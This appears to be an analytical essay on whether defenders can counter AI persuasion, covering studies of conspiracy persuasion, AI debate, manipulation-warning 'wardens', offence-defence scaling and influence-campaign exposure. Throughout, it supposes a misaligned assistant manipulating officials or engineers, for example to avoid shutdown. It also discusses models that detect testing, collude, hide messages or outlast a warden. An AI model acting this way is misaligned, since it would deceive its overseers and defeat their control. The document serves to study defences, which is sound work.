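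Republican strategist Eric Wilson explains in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over only if the voter responds. If this campaign worked the same way, the 98.3% of recipients who didn't reply never read anything the AI wrote, so its skill had little to do with that reply rate.

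### Does a lost election show that AI persuasion failed?

Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that persuasiveness is "easy" compared with getting someone's attention and then shifting a view they already hold. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that a chatbot costs a campaign between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. These figures include the cost of reaching people. The conversation costs very little, so most of the money presumably goes on getting people's attention, and a campaign with a more persuasive chatbot would still have to pay for that.

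Tadepalli makes a similar case, calling the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants give the AI their time and trust it as a source by default. In support, Tadepalli points out that Republicans ran most of the AI-generated advertisements. If these had worked, Tadepalli reasons, there would have been a late swing to the Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

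The polling argument is weak. If an advertisement changed someone's mind in September, the October polls would already have included the change, so a polling error could reveal only persuasion in the last few days. Polls also go wrong for reasons unrelated to persuasion. National polls put Democrats about 9 points ahead, but the party was on course to win the House vote by about 14. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, attributes most of the error to pollsters' assumptions about who would turn out. An error of that size could easily hide a small effect in the other direction. If the advertisements cut the Republicans' losing margin from 15 points to 14, nobody could tell from the result.

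Voters also saw advertising from the other side. Between 12 and 25 October, 93% of Senate advertising money in Georgia supported the Democrat, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. Democrats also attacked the use of AI itself. Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report that they presented the advertisements as typical of a party that "doesn't care about the truth". This form of counter-persuasion can discredit many advertisements at once because it attacks their source. The election result is consistent with voters ignoring the AI-generated advertisements, but also with voters seeing them and discounting them after hearing the Democrats' criticism.

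AI-generated advertisements are also a poor test of the ability that the experiments measured. A campaign may use AI only to make a video faster or more cheaply. The AI probably beat the champion debaters through conversations full of facts, which are impossible in a 30-second advertisement.

Tadepalli also looks at social media, where exposed foreign influence operations have attracted little attention and the visible bot accounts seem unconvincing. But people recognise only the bots that are easy to spot, and a successful one might look like an ordinary user. The eight-week experiment doesn't have this problem, because random assignment reveals an effect whether or not anybody notices the persuasion. It supports Simon and Tadepalli's argument much better than the midterms do.

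### Defenders need attention too

Inattention also limits defenders, because warnings and second sources only help people who read them. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, studied a case in which the second source was free and easy to use. They recruited 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave some of them 18 months of access to software that bypassed China's internet censorship, which let them read blocked news sites such as the BBC, Reuters and *The New York Times*.

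In a study of students in China, nearly half of those given software to bypass internet censorship never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked news sites. Under 5% of the students who received only the software used it to read foreign news, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre.

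Chen and Yang encouraged some of the students to read foreign news. Over four months, they sent newsletters introducing foreign websites, then paid small sums for correct answers in news quizzes. Even after the encouragement ended, these students spent on average 435% more time on foreign news sites. They learned more about censored events and became more sceptical of the government and more pessimistic about the economy. Of the students who started reading foreign news because of the encouragement, 23% later paid to keep their access.

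A few months of encouragement had lasting effects, so fear or a lack of interest in politics can't easily explain why the other students didn't read foreign news. Chen and Yang think students had underestimated how useful the information would be. "We need to tell people where to look," Yang says in the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019).

An AI defender that people must choose to open could go unused for the same reason. Someone who has heard only one side may see no need for a second opinion. But the experiment suggests a remedy. A company could require its safety engineers to check important claims with a separate AI for a few months, and some would probably continue after seeing it catch mistakes. The whole team would need to take part, because what a few members learned might not spread to the rest. When one student followed foreign news and knew about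 a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too, but Chen and Yang calculate that this effect was far too small to inform the whole student population.

In an election, inattention limits both parties, because they have to win the same voters' attention. But it can heavily favour an AI assistant that already has the attention of the person it works with. Suppose a misaligned assistant can move an official by 10 points. A defender could move the official 10 points back, but there is only a 5% chance that the official consults the defender. The average net effect is then 10 − 0.5, or 9.5 points. An automatic warning would improve the defender's chances, provided the official reads it.

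### An adviser people consult every day

Voters rarely give a chatbot the chance to influence their vote. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of US conversations with Anthropic's Claude were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss an election about once every 20 weeks. A misaligned AI trying to change many votes through casual remarks would therefore have few openings.

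An AI that an official uses for work would have far more opportunity to persuade, because all the obstacles that weakened the covert chatbot would be smaller. When a politician asks for a briefing on their staff, the assistant can criticise an adviser without waiting for the subject to come up, and it can write several pages. It may also be able to time its case so that little of the effect fades before the decision.

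A side experiment within the eight-week study gives some idea of the difference. During the four introductory weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the same chatbot. They instructed it to present social media favourably to some participants and to give the others a balanced account. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. That is about five times the effect of the passing remarks about basic income, though the subject and the comparison group were different.

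It is less clear whether trust makes an AI more persuasive. Participants who trusted the service before the covert persuasion began moved by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for the rest, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They had used the chatbot for only four weeks and had been told that the study might expose them to persuasion, whereas an official might have relied on an assistant for years without any such warning.

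People may also resist an AI less than they would resist a colleague. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), all the participants debated with an AI, but some believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. If officials react the same way, an AI would meet less opposition from them as well as from rivals. But Tomaino's participants discussed matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Chen and colleagues also found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether or not it posed as a human.

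The established views Simon describes would still protect some people. A politician who has worked with an adviser for ten years has plenty of evidence of the adviser's loyalty, and one bad briefing may not outweigh it. An engineer reading a test log for the first time has no such history.

The covert chatbot also had no control over what else its users read. It could add a sentence or two to an answer, but users still got their news, mail and colleagues' opinions elsewhere. In Rushing's example, the assistant controls much of what reaches the politician, so it could turn the politician against the adviser by leaving things out, without the politician having to pay attention to any argument.

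## Does defence keep up when both sides have capable models?

An official who reads an AI defender's warning still has to decide whether to believe it. When both sides have capable models, much depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning which side gains more from them. The defender might have the easier job because true claims persuade better than false ones, or because spotting manipulation takes less skill than carrying it out. Recent experiments give more support to the second explanation, although true claims do better when both sides speak than when only one does.

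### Is the truth easier to argue for?

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether truth has an advantage in persuasion, using four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot was then assigned at random to argue for or against the theory, and afterwards the participant rated their belief again. Fact-checking software classified 91% of the theories as false, so the chatbot arguing against them was nearly always defending the true position.

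The table shows how many points belief moved in the direction the AI was arguing. The researchers allowed the models to lie in every row except the third.

| AI | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
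| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

When the models could lie, arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage, though it produced more very large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one.

Participants didn't think worse of the AI during the conversation when it lied. In the first two experiments, they thought the chatbot promoting the theory had stronger arguments, gave them more new information and was less adversarial than the truthful one. In the first, their trust in AI also rose more than it did among people who heard the truth. For the contest with champion debaters, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and listeners'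 sense that their partner had lied. An AI that has spent months earning an official's trust could therefore lie without the official noticing.

### What a correction can undo

The corrections were more encouraging for defenders. After the AI had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second copy of the model rebutted the first copy's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending almost 6 points below its starting level. Subtracting the two sides' separate effects would have left belief about 1.5 points above that level. One participant's belief in a theory about chemicals sprayed from aircraft rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o invented evidence for it, then fell to 10 after the correction.

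Participants don't seem to have simply followed whichever AI spoke last. In the fourth experiment, correcting a debunking AI's false claims did not reverse its effect.

But the correction had nearly every advantage. It came straight after the lie, it addressed the specific false claims, the researchers vouched for it, and the misleading AI couldn't reply. In Rushing's example of the politician and the adviser, people have a month to absorb the accusation, and nobody with authority announces that it was false. The experiments show that a lie from an AI need not leave a lasting belief, but not how well a late or disputed correction would work.

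### Instructions to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This cut the share of clearly false claims it made when promoting a theory from about 23% to 6%. Its effect when promoting one fell by roughly two-thirds, while its effect when debunking hardly changed.

Part of the drop came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. In the other conversations, its effect was still 64% of the standard model's.

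That remaining effect came mostly from true statements, because an AI can mislead people by choosing which facts to mention. Suppose an assistant tells a politician that an adviser missed four meetings last month, but leaves out that the adviser was in hospital. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct. To defend the adviser, a second AI would need information about the hospital stay and would have to connect it to the missed meetings.

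GPT-5.2 behaved as if it already had the accuracy instruction. When the researchers asked it to promote theories, it complied in only 21% of conversations and usually argued the other side, so belief fell by 14 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, compared with 41% to 89% for the other three models in that experiment. A developer can therefore make a model much harder for other people to misuse. This protects the public from a propagandist who rents a chatbot, but less so from a misaligned AI, which might ignore the instruction or follow it only when someone is checking.

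### What people would repeat

The truth had a much clearer advantage when participants decided what to tell others. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the proportion of people who would publish a post supporting the theory by about 24 percentage points, and raised the proportion who would publish one against it by 22. Claude and Grok raised the proportion who would publish a supporting post by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance, and Gemini had no detectable effect.

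The gap was just as large among people whose private belief had not moved towards the AI's position. Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care when they might spread something false, and that debunking bots could have an advantage in an online contest even if both sides change equally many minds. The researchers used mock posts because they did not want to put conspiracy theories online.

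This helps most where a falsehood has to spread from person to person, as it does in an election. It gives less protection to an engineer who decides alone whether to leave a system running. Requiring the engineer to write down the reasons for colleagues might help, since people seem more careful about claims that others will read.

### Two AIs in front of one listener

In the conspiracy experiments, the two sides never argued with each other. Researchers studying AI debate have come closer to a real contest. They have compared a debate between two AIs in front of a human judge with a single AI arguing for an answer picked at random.

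In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. Two copies of GPT-4o debated for three rounds with access to reference sources, and the judges could question either copy.

| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Two opposed AIs | 63.2% | 70.1% |
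| One AI | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The second AI mainly protected people who were already right. Judges with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with one AI and 8.6% of sessions with two. Judges were also less likely to be confident and wrong with two AIs.

The sessions with one AI suggest that the truth may have an advantage. The AI changed the judge's mind 75% of the time when it argued for the truth to a judge who had started out wrong, and 51% of the time when it argued for a falsehood to a judge who had started out right. But judges who started out right may also have known more about the subject, which could explain some of the gap. The AI debaters worked from scientific sources, whereas the models in most of the conspiracy experiments could make things up.

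In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) split 507 participants across five set-ups, using unfamiliar topics in science and technology and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while it ended at about 50% with a single AI. Some of the gain from debate may not come from the arguments, because accuracy that starts below 50% on a two-option question tends to rise towards 50% if people are partly guessing.

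Groups did somewhat better than individuals. When the researchers combined several people's answers after a debate, giving more weight to people who were more confident, 65.3% of group decisions were correct. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. A company deciding whether to keep an AI running might therefore do better to have several people hear both sides and vote separately than to leave the choice to one engineer.

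Debate worked less well when weaker AI models replaced the human judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Using an automated judge could therefore make the contest easier for an attacker.

These experiments suggest that hearing two skilful AIs can leave people better informed, at least on questions with a known answer. The evidence on matters of opinion is thinner. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that 59% of participants who talked with chatbots that always opposed them changed their opinion, compared with 31% in a group with balanced chatbots. That fits the idea that opposing messages offset each other, but only 83 people took part, and the share was about as low (33%) among those whose chatbots agreed with them.

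Both debate experiments were also unusually fair, because the two debaters were copies of the same model and took equal turns. Carro and colleagues also asked their debaters to keep each turn within 100 words. These conditions remove the advantage AI gets from producing more text. Similarly, human experts matched an AI when it was slowed to their pace. A misaligned AI in an ordinary office chat would not face these limits.

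The effect of a skill gap between advocates is harder to measure, because the more skilled advocate may also have the better case. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) avoid this problem by using 15 court cases on which the real judges disagreed. They vary the skill of the AI advocates on each side and track how often an AI judge's decision changes. A similar test with human judges would show how much being the less skilled advocate hurts a defender.

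### A weaker AI that gives warnings

A defender may only need to make the listener suspicious at the right moment, not win a debate. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested this with 120 people, who each made four decisions with an AI's help: which of two candidates to hire, which business strategy to present to a board, which fund to invest in, and whether to give a coding assistant access to their files. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting them to hire the weaker candidate or pick a fund with a high broker's fee.

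Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and could send them private warnings. The warden couldn't see the first AI's private reasoning or block its messages. The first AI was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the older and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

People made the choice the AI was secretly steering them towards 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The 35-point difference measures the warden's effect, but the 65.4% overstates the effect of manipulation because it includes some people who would have made that choice anyway. The drop was 45 points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the board presentation. It was only 19 points for the hiring decision, and could have been due to chance.

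The warden also interfered with honest advice. When the first AI had no hidden goal, the share of people who made the right choice was 8.6 percentage points lower with a warden than without. In the hiring decision, the warden too often mistook an honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the user. In the investment decision, it encouraged some people to avoid risk when the riskier fund was the better one. Not all of the drop was harmful, since people who refused to give the coding assistant full access to a folder usually offered it the particular files it needed.

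Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common manipulation is. If a bad decision does the same harm whether manipulation or a false alarm caused it, the warden does more good than harm only when at least one conversation in five is manipulative. If only one in 1,000 is, a successful manipulation has to do about 250 times as much harm as a false alarm for the warden to be worthwhile. An engineer's decision about shutting down a dangerous AI could easily meet that condition, but most everyday purchases would not. This is a reason to use wardens for particular decisions instead of leaving them on all day. Users might also learn to ignore a warden that is always on.

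Wachowiak and colleagues then replaced the human users with AI models and ran 16,212 simulated conversations in 14 situations. The hidden-goal AI succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden and 12.3% with one. The warden also reduced the effect of honest advice by 14.8 points, a larger drop than with people.

The simulations also show that the warden's own ability mattered little. In each model family, the most capable model tried to manipulate the least capable, and the warden could be weak, middling or as strong as the attacker.

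| Warden | Attacker's success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| As weak as the target | 13.5% |
| Middling | 12.8% |
| As strong as the attacker | 10.8% |

The weak warden provided nearly nine-tenths as much protection as the strong one. Optimists have argued that recognising manipulation takes about as much skill as producing it, and here it seems to have taken less. The result is also evidence against the fear that only a copy of the most advanced model could counter that model's persuasion. But simulated users are an imperfect guide, because no single model accurately predicted how people would behave.

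The situations also favoured the warden. Human participants could see the candidates' profiles or details of the funds, so after a warning they could check evidence that the attacker did not control. The attacker had a conversation of about ten turns and no history of useful work with the user. It never saw the warnings, so it could answer them only if the user brought them up. An AI that expected a warden might behave well for months before making one harmful request that looked routine.

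### Discrediting the source

Attacking a persuader's credibility takes less effort than answering its arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested such an attack on 2,144 Americans who held a mistaken economic belief, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before ChatGPT tried to correct the belief, some participants read that its training data favoured the party they opposed and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians.

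The warning reduced the AI's effect by 28%, with a plausible range of 16% to 40%. The share of people who completely gave up their mistaken belief fell from 34% to 22%. In the transcripts, people who had read the warning kept listening, but they wrote more and argued back more. The warning had a similar effect on supporters of both parties.

A defender could use such a warning against a manipulative AI, but in this experiment the AI had been told to be truthful, and the warning kept people from learning something. A misaligned AI could use similar warnings against its opponents, for example by telling an official, perhaps truthfully, that the safety team's AI comes from a competitor with an interest in delay. If warnings reduced the persuasive effect of both sides' AIs by 28%, neither side would gain an advantage, but people would become harder to persuade of anything, including that a system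 is dangerous.

The warden was more selective, since it took 35 points from the manipulative AI and less than 9 from the honest one. A general accusation of bias isn't selective in this way, because it applies to everything the AI says.

People can also be trained to resist persuasion, which requires no second AI at the moment of decision. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), some participants played the part of a language model going through its training, for example by choosing the next word in a sentence or imitating sample answers. Others watched a video on the history of AI. A chatbot then asked people from both groups to donate to charity, tried to get money out of them for no stated reason, or steered them towards a featured hotel. Among the 274 participants, the odds of giving in were 42% lower for those who had done the training. If half of the untrained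 group gave in, about 37% of the trained group would.

The estimate is imprecise and only just distinguishable from zero. The training also seems to have made people somewhat less likely to give to charity, so it may partly have taught them to refuse requests in general. One sign of better judgement is that, among participants who paid, trained ones gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot that had no cause than untrained ones did, although Fan and colleagues did not establish that these differences were more than chance.

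### Training detectors against deliberate manipulators

All these defences rely on forms of manipulation that people already know about. Another AI safety researcher has proposed a way to find new ones before a misaligned AI uses them. Developers would deliberately train a model to mislead people, study how it succeeds, and use the results to train a separate detector. The proposal has four steps:

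1. A persuader AI tries to convince volunteers of both true and false statements, while the current detector helps the volunteers.
2. An analyst AI compares the conversations and describes the techniques that worked, in terms a person can understand.
3. The detector learns to recognise those techniques, and people check a random sample of its warnings.
4. The persuader trains against the improved detector, and the cycle repeats.

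The developers would release the detector and keep the manipulative model locked away. They would repeat the process for each new generation of models, so that the detector stayed ahead of the models the public was using. They could also train their ordinary models not to use the manipulative techniques. If one of those models later did so anyway, perhaps to persuade staff that a safety test was unnecessary, the detector's warning would also be evidence that the model was misaligned.

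The proposal distinguishes between symmetric techniques, which work about equally well for true and false claims, and asymmetric ones, which work much better for true claims. Flattery is symmetric because a compliment doesn't help a listener tell truth from falsehood. Inviting the listener to repeat a test on their own computer is asymmetric because the test will usually expose a false claim.

Training with a detector should push honest persuaders towards asymmetric techniques. Once the detector has learned that these usually accompany the truth, an honest AI gains by using them. A lying AI can't easily do the same and has to use symmetric techniques, which the detector rates as more suspicious. If this works, the training will give the truth an advantage that it doesn't get from listeners alone.

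The conspiracy experiments give a rough example. Filling a conversation with factual claims was a symmetric technique as long as the AI could invent them. Requiring the AI to be accurate made the technique more asymmetric, because fewer good facts supported the false side. It was still not fully asymmetric, since the AI could mislead people by selecting which true facts to present.

A detector would often have to report probabilities. Suppose it finds that lying AIs structure an argument in a certain way three times as often as honest ones. If one message in 100 is deceptive, a message with that structure has only about a 3% chance of being deceptive. This would justify a closer look but not an accusation. The detector could then question the AI, or give it the same task with one detail changed. For example, if a coding AI says it wrote a program in an odd way to make it faster, the detector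 could change the task so that writing it that way no longer creates a security weakness, and see whether the AI still does it.

The most serious objection is that the research would produce a list of effective ways to manipulate people. One commenter on the proposal compared it to experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Criminals and political operatives could use the list as soon as it leaked, while everyone else would still have to install a detector or go through training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the same problem for defensive AI in general, noting that a tool for finding software flaws also helps attackers exploit them. It treats how to tilt the balance towards safety as an open question.

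The same commenter gave a reason to doubt that people have many undiscovered weaknesses. Humans have been deceiving one another, and learning to resist deception, for as long as they have had language. Any simple trick that worked on nearly everyone would probably be common knowledge by now, and people would have developed some resistance to it. If so, the techniques most worth finding are those that only a superhuman persuader could use, and developers following the proposal can find them only once they have such a persuader to study.

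### What changes as both sides grow stronger

Even if defenders cope with today's models, the balance could shift as both sides improve. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied such shifts in wars and cyberattacks. They found that when both sides invest more, the attacker often benefits at first and the defender benefits later.

For example, if a country can afford to wall off only half its border, an invader will go around the wall. Doubling the country's budget lets it wall off the whole border, so its protection more than doubles, even if the invader's budget doubles too.

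Their model of software attacks works in a similar way. A program has a fixed number of flaws, and both sides search for them. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't found it. The same calculation can be applied to manipulation, purely as an illustration. Suppose there are 100 techniques that would work on a particular official, and that each side discovers them at random. Then, on average:

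**Usable techniques = techniques the attacker knows × share of all techniques the defender doesn't know**

If each side knows 10 of the 100 techniques, the defender will have missed 90% of the attacker's, so 9 are usable. If each side knows 50, the number rises to 25. If each knows all 100, it falls to zero.

The table adds two less favourable cases. One unit of effort finds one technique until none are left. In the last column, the defender works as hard as the attacker, but a technique the defender knows about still works half as well as an unknown one, so it counts as half.

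| Attacker's effort | Equal defender | Defender with half the effort | Equal defender, but warnings only half work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 150 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

A defender who makes half the effort eventually catches up, but only after a long period in which the attacker keeps gaining. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that even this depends on organisations paying for their defence. If the attacker improves and the defender does not, more capable AI helps the attacker.

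The last column is the most worrying, because the attacker never loses its gains. It is close to what the warden study found, where warnings cut the manipulative AI's success by slightly more than half. Garfinkel and Dafoe list conditions that are together enough for defence to win in the end. One is that an attack fails at any point that is fully protected. Repairing a software flaw usually meets this condition, but telling a person that someone is flattering them does not, since they may enjoy the flattery anyway. Making warnings more effective could therefore matter more than teaching detectors to recognise more techniques.

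Another of their conditions is that the defender can eventually cover everything. In the illustration, when each side knows 99 of the 100 techniques, the attacker still has on average about one technique that the defender doesn't know. That would hardly matter in an election, but it could be enough against a single engineer.

Missile defence may never meet this condition. A defensive missile stops one incoming missile at most, and some miss. If each side fires 10 missiles and 90% of the interceptions succeed, one gets through. If each side fires 100, 10 get through. More investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker, no matter how much they have already invested.

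Persuasion probably has elements of both cases. A detector that has learned to recognise false urgency can recognise it in every later message, which resembles repairing a flaw. Invented test results are more like missiles, because defenders have to check each one separately. As AI improves, defenders might therefore deal with manipulative techniques sooner than with large numbers of specific falsehoods. They could reduce the number of falsehoods by limiting how much an AI may submit before a decision, as the debate experiments did with short turns.

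Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks that work by deceiving people to future research, so their results are not findings about persuasion. Their model does give one reason for optimism, which is that defenders gain when they and attackers tend to discover the same flaws, because they have already fixed the flaws that attackers find. Defenders who search for manipulation techniques using models similar to the attacker's should benefit in the same way, which supports the proposal to train detectors against deliberate manipulators.

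Learning known manipulation techniques would help defenders less against an AI far more capable than any model they can study. The warden experiments used commercially available models and goals the researchers had written themselves, so the weak wardens succeeded against a familiar kind of manipulation. Suppose weaker models can discover 100 techniques, and a superhuman AI knows 20 more that they could not discover. Defenders could learn all 100 and still have no protection against the other 20.

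## Would defenders be independent and in a position to act?

Knowing an attacker's techniques is little use to a defender that gains nothing by exposing them or never sees the conversation. Economists have studied the motive to expose others since the 1980s, mostly among sellers, lawyers and newspapers.

### When rivals have a reason to tell the truth

Courts and free-press laws rest partly on the idea that each side will reveal what the other leaves out. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examined this idea for advocates who can withhold facts but can't fake them, like a seller who can choose whether to show a buyer a test certificate. A shrewd buyer who knows what the seller could prove might not need a rival seller, because a missing certificate suggests a bad result. Less sophisticated or less informed buyers need help, and competition generally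 doesn't give them the full truth unless the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed.

The full truth is guaranteed to come out if, whatever it is, at least one advocate wants it known. The number of advocates matters much less, because ten who would all rather hide a fact are no better than one.

Competition can even leave people less informed. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) gives an example with two drug companies, each selling a drug that works well for 20% of patients. Half the patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only a drug that will probably work for them. If neither company publishes anything, each sells to 25% of patients. If both publish trials that tell patients whether the drugs will work for them, each sells to 34%. But neither publishes, because a company that publishes alone sells to only 20% while its rival sells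 to 40%. Many patients learn from the trial that the tested drug won't help them, so they try the other one.

The drug companies stop withholding results if each can test the other's drug, since each then gains by publishing its rival's results. More generally, Gentzkow and Kamenica find that competition is sure to reveal at least as much as coordination only if any one rival could reveal whatever they could all reveal together. This is an argument for letting AI developers test one another's models. If each developer can read only its own model's logs, it is in the same position as a drug company that can test only its own product.

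Some laboratory evidence suggests that rivals would help. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye found experimentally that two competing senders who spoke publicly, one after the other, revealed more in total than a single sender did.

### Two advocates with the same secret

Rivals can share an interest in withholding information. Suppose a company is choosing between AI systems A and B, and each argues for itself. A has a security flaw, and B makes mistakes in legal documents. Both can also tell when someone is testing them, so their good safety results mean little. Each system knows all three facts, and the company will use neither system if it learns that both can detect testing.

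| What the company learns | A's chance of selection | B's chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three facts | 50% | 50% |
| B's legal mistakes only | 100% | 0% |
| A's flaw and B's mistakes | 50% | 50% |
| That the safety results mean little | 0% | 0% |

Each system gains by exposing the other's weakness, so the company learns about both. Neither gains by discussing the safety tests, so the company hears a fierce and accurate argument that leaves out the most important fact. This happens without any secret agreement between the two systems.

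Adding a third system with the same problem would change nothing, but a single auditor with a reason to find the problem would reveal it. The company could also ask both systems whether the tests are reliable and treat an evasive answer as a sign that they are not. But it would have to think of asking, and an AI can lie, whereas these models assume that advocates cannot.

Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that everyone hears every message, which doesn't hold in a private conversation. They further assume that nobody can drown out a rival with useless messages, which is doubtful for AI systems that seem to have beaten champion debaters by saying more.

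### Few suppliers, many copies

A handful of companies supply the most capable models, so an official who consults a second AI may be consulting another copy of the first. Even a different company's model was probably trained on much of the same text. The same trick may therefore work on both, even if neither is trying to help an attacker.

Suppose an AI checker misses 30 of every 100 manipulation attempts. Three such checkers that fail independently would together miss about 3. But if 15 of the 30 misses exploit a weakness that all three share, the three together still miss more than 15, and adding more checkers with the same weakness barely helps.

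Collusion is worse, because a colluding checker notices the manipulation but doesn't report it. Copies of a model with the same hidden aim might collude without communicating, since each could work out what the others would do. In laboratory tests, some models have also passed hidden messages to one another, usually when the set-up encouraged it. Models from competing companies are less likely to share an aim, but as the example of A and B shows, they could still share an interest in keeping safety tests weak.

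People and institutions outside the AI industry don't have these weaknesses. The evidence is mixed on how quickly they respond and how much they respond to.

### Journalists and watchdogs

In November 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, exposed a network of more than 400 apparently fake accounts. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* describes thousands of posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, mostly about whether the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell advanced AI chips to China. The accounts took Nvidia's side, insulted lawmakers who disagreed and dismissed calls to slow AI development. Dozens of them sent more than 100 replies to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who wants tighter limits on chip sales.

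The investigation traced the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. Nvidia said it had only recently learned of the accounts and could not find out who was behind them. The network had been active on this subject since November 2025, about a year before its exposure.

Watchdogs were much faster in January 2026, when more than a dozen conservative influencers attacked a bill to block sales of advanced chips to China. Within about two days, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) pointed out suspicious similarities between the posts. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that two of them contained the same unusual typing error, but noted that no direct evidence linked the influencers to a paid campaign. Evidence of payment can take longer to find. In November, *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* (Udinmwen,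 2026) described an investigation into more than 80 influencers, with 14 million followers, who had reportedly taken money to promote chip sales to China.

Investigators had repeated wording to compare, but an AI could easily give every account its own style and arguments. The campaigns that watchdogs catch within days may therefore be the careless ones. The exposures also don't show whether the campaigns changed anyone's mind.

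Competition between news organisations doesn't always help either. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two outlets can each publish quickly or investigate thoroughly. Two thorough reports would be three times as precise as two quick ones. But the time an outlet takes also reveals how good its reporters are, so if both outlets care mainly about winning customers, both publish quickly.

### What AI companies see

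AI companies can see what a campaign's operators ask a chatbot to do. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) traces social media posts written with ChatGPT to a supposed research institute in Israel. The institute published an index of national "sovereignty" that was favorable to Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The operators had used ChatGPT for little more than publicity, but that was enough to expose the larger operation. Even so, OpenAI's report came 18 months after the website was registered.

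OpenAI rates such campaigns on a scale that Nimmo (2020) designed in *The Breakout Scale* for investigators who need to compare operations that are still running.

| Category | How far the campaign has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading further on any |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
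| Four | Mainstream news media |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat the message |
| Six | It prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

OpenAI put the Russian campaign at the lower end of Category Three. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) assigns Category One to a campaign from China that criticised American tariffs and technology policy. The same report describes accounts posing as Americans to complain that data centres raise electricity bills, which drew little response from real Americans.

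These low ratings are good evidence that few people saw the campaigns, but not that the campaigns failed to persuade those who did. Nimmo chose to measure spread because investigators can't practically measure changes in opinion during an operation, and added that they very seldom find an operation at its start. On this scale, an AI that persuaded a single engineer to leave it switched on would look like Category One until somebody traced the decision back to the conversation, and would then move to Category Six.

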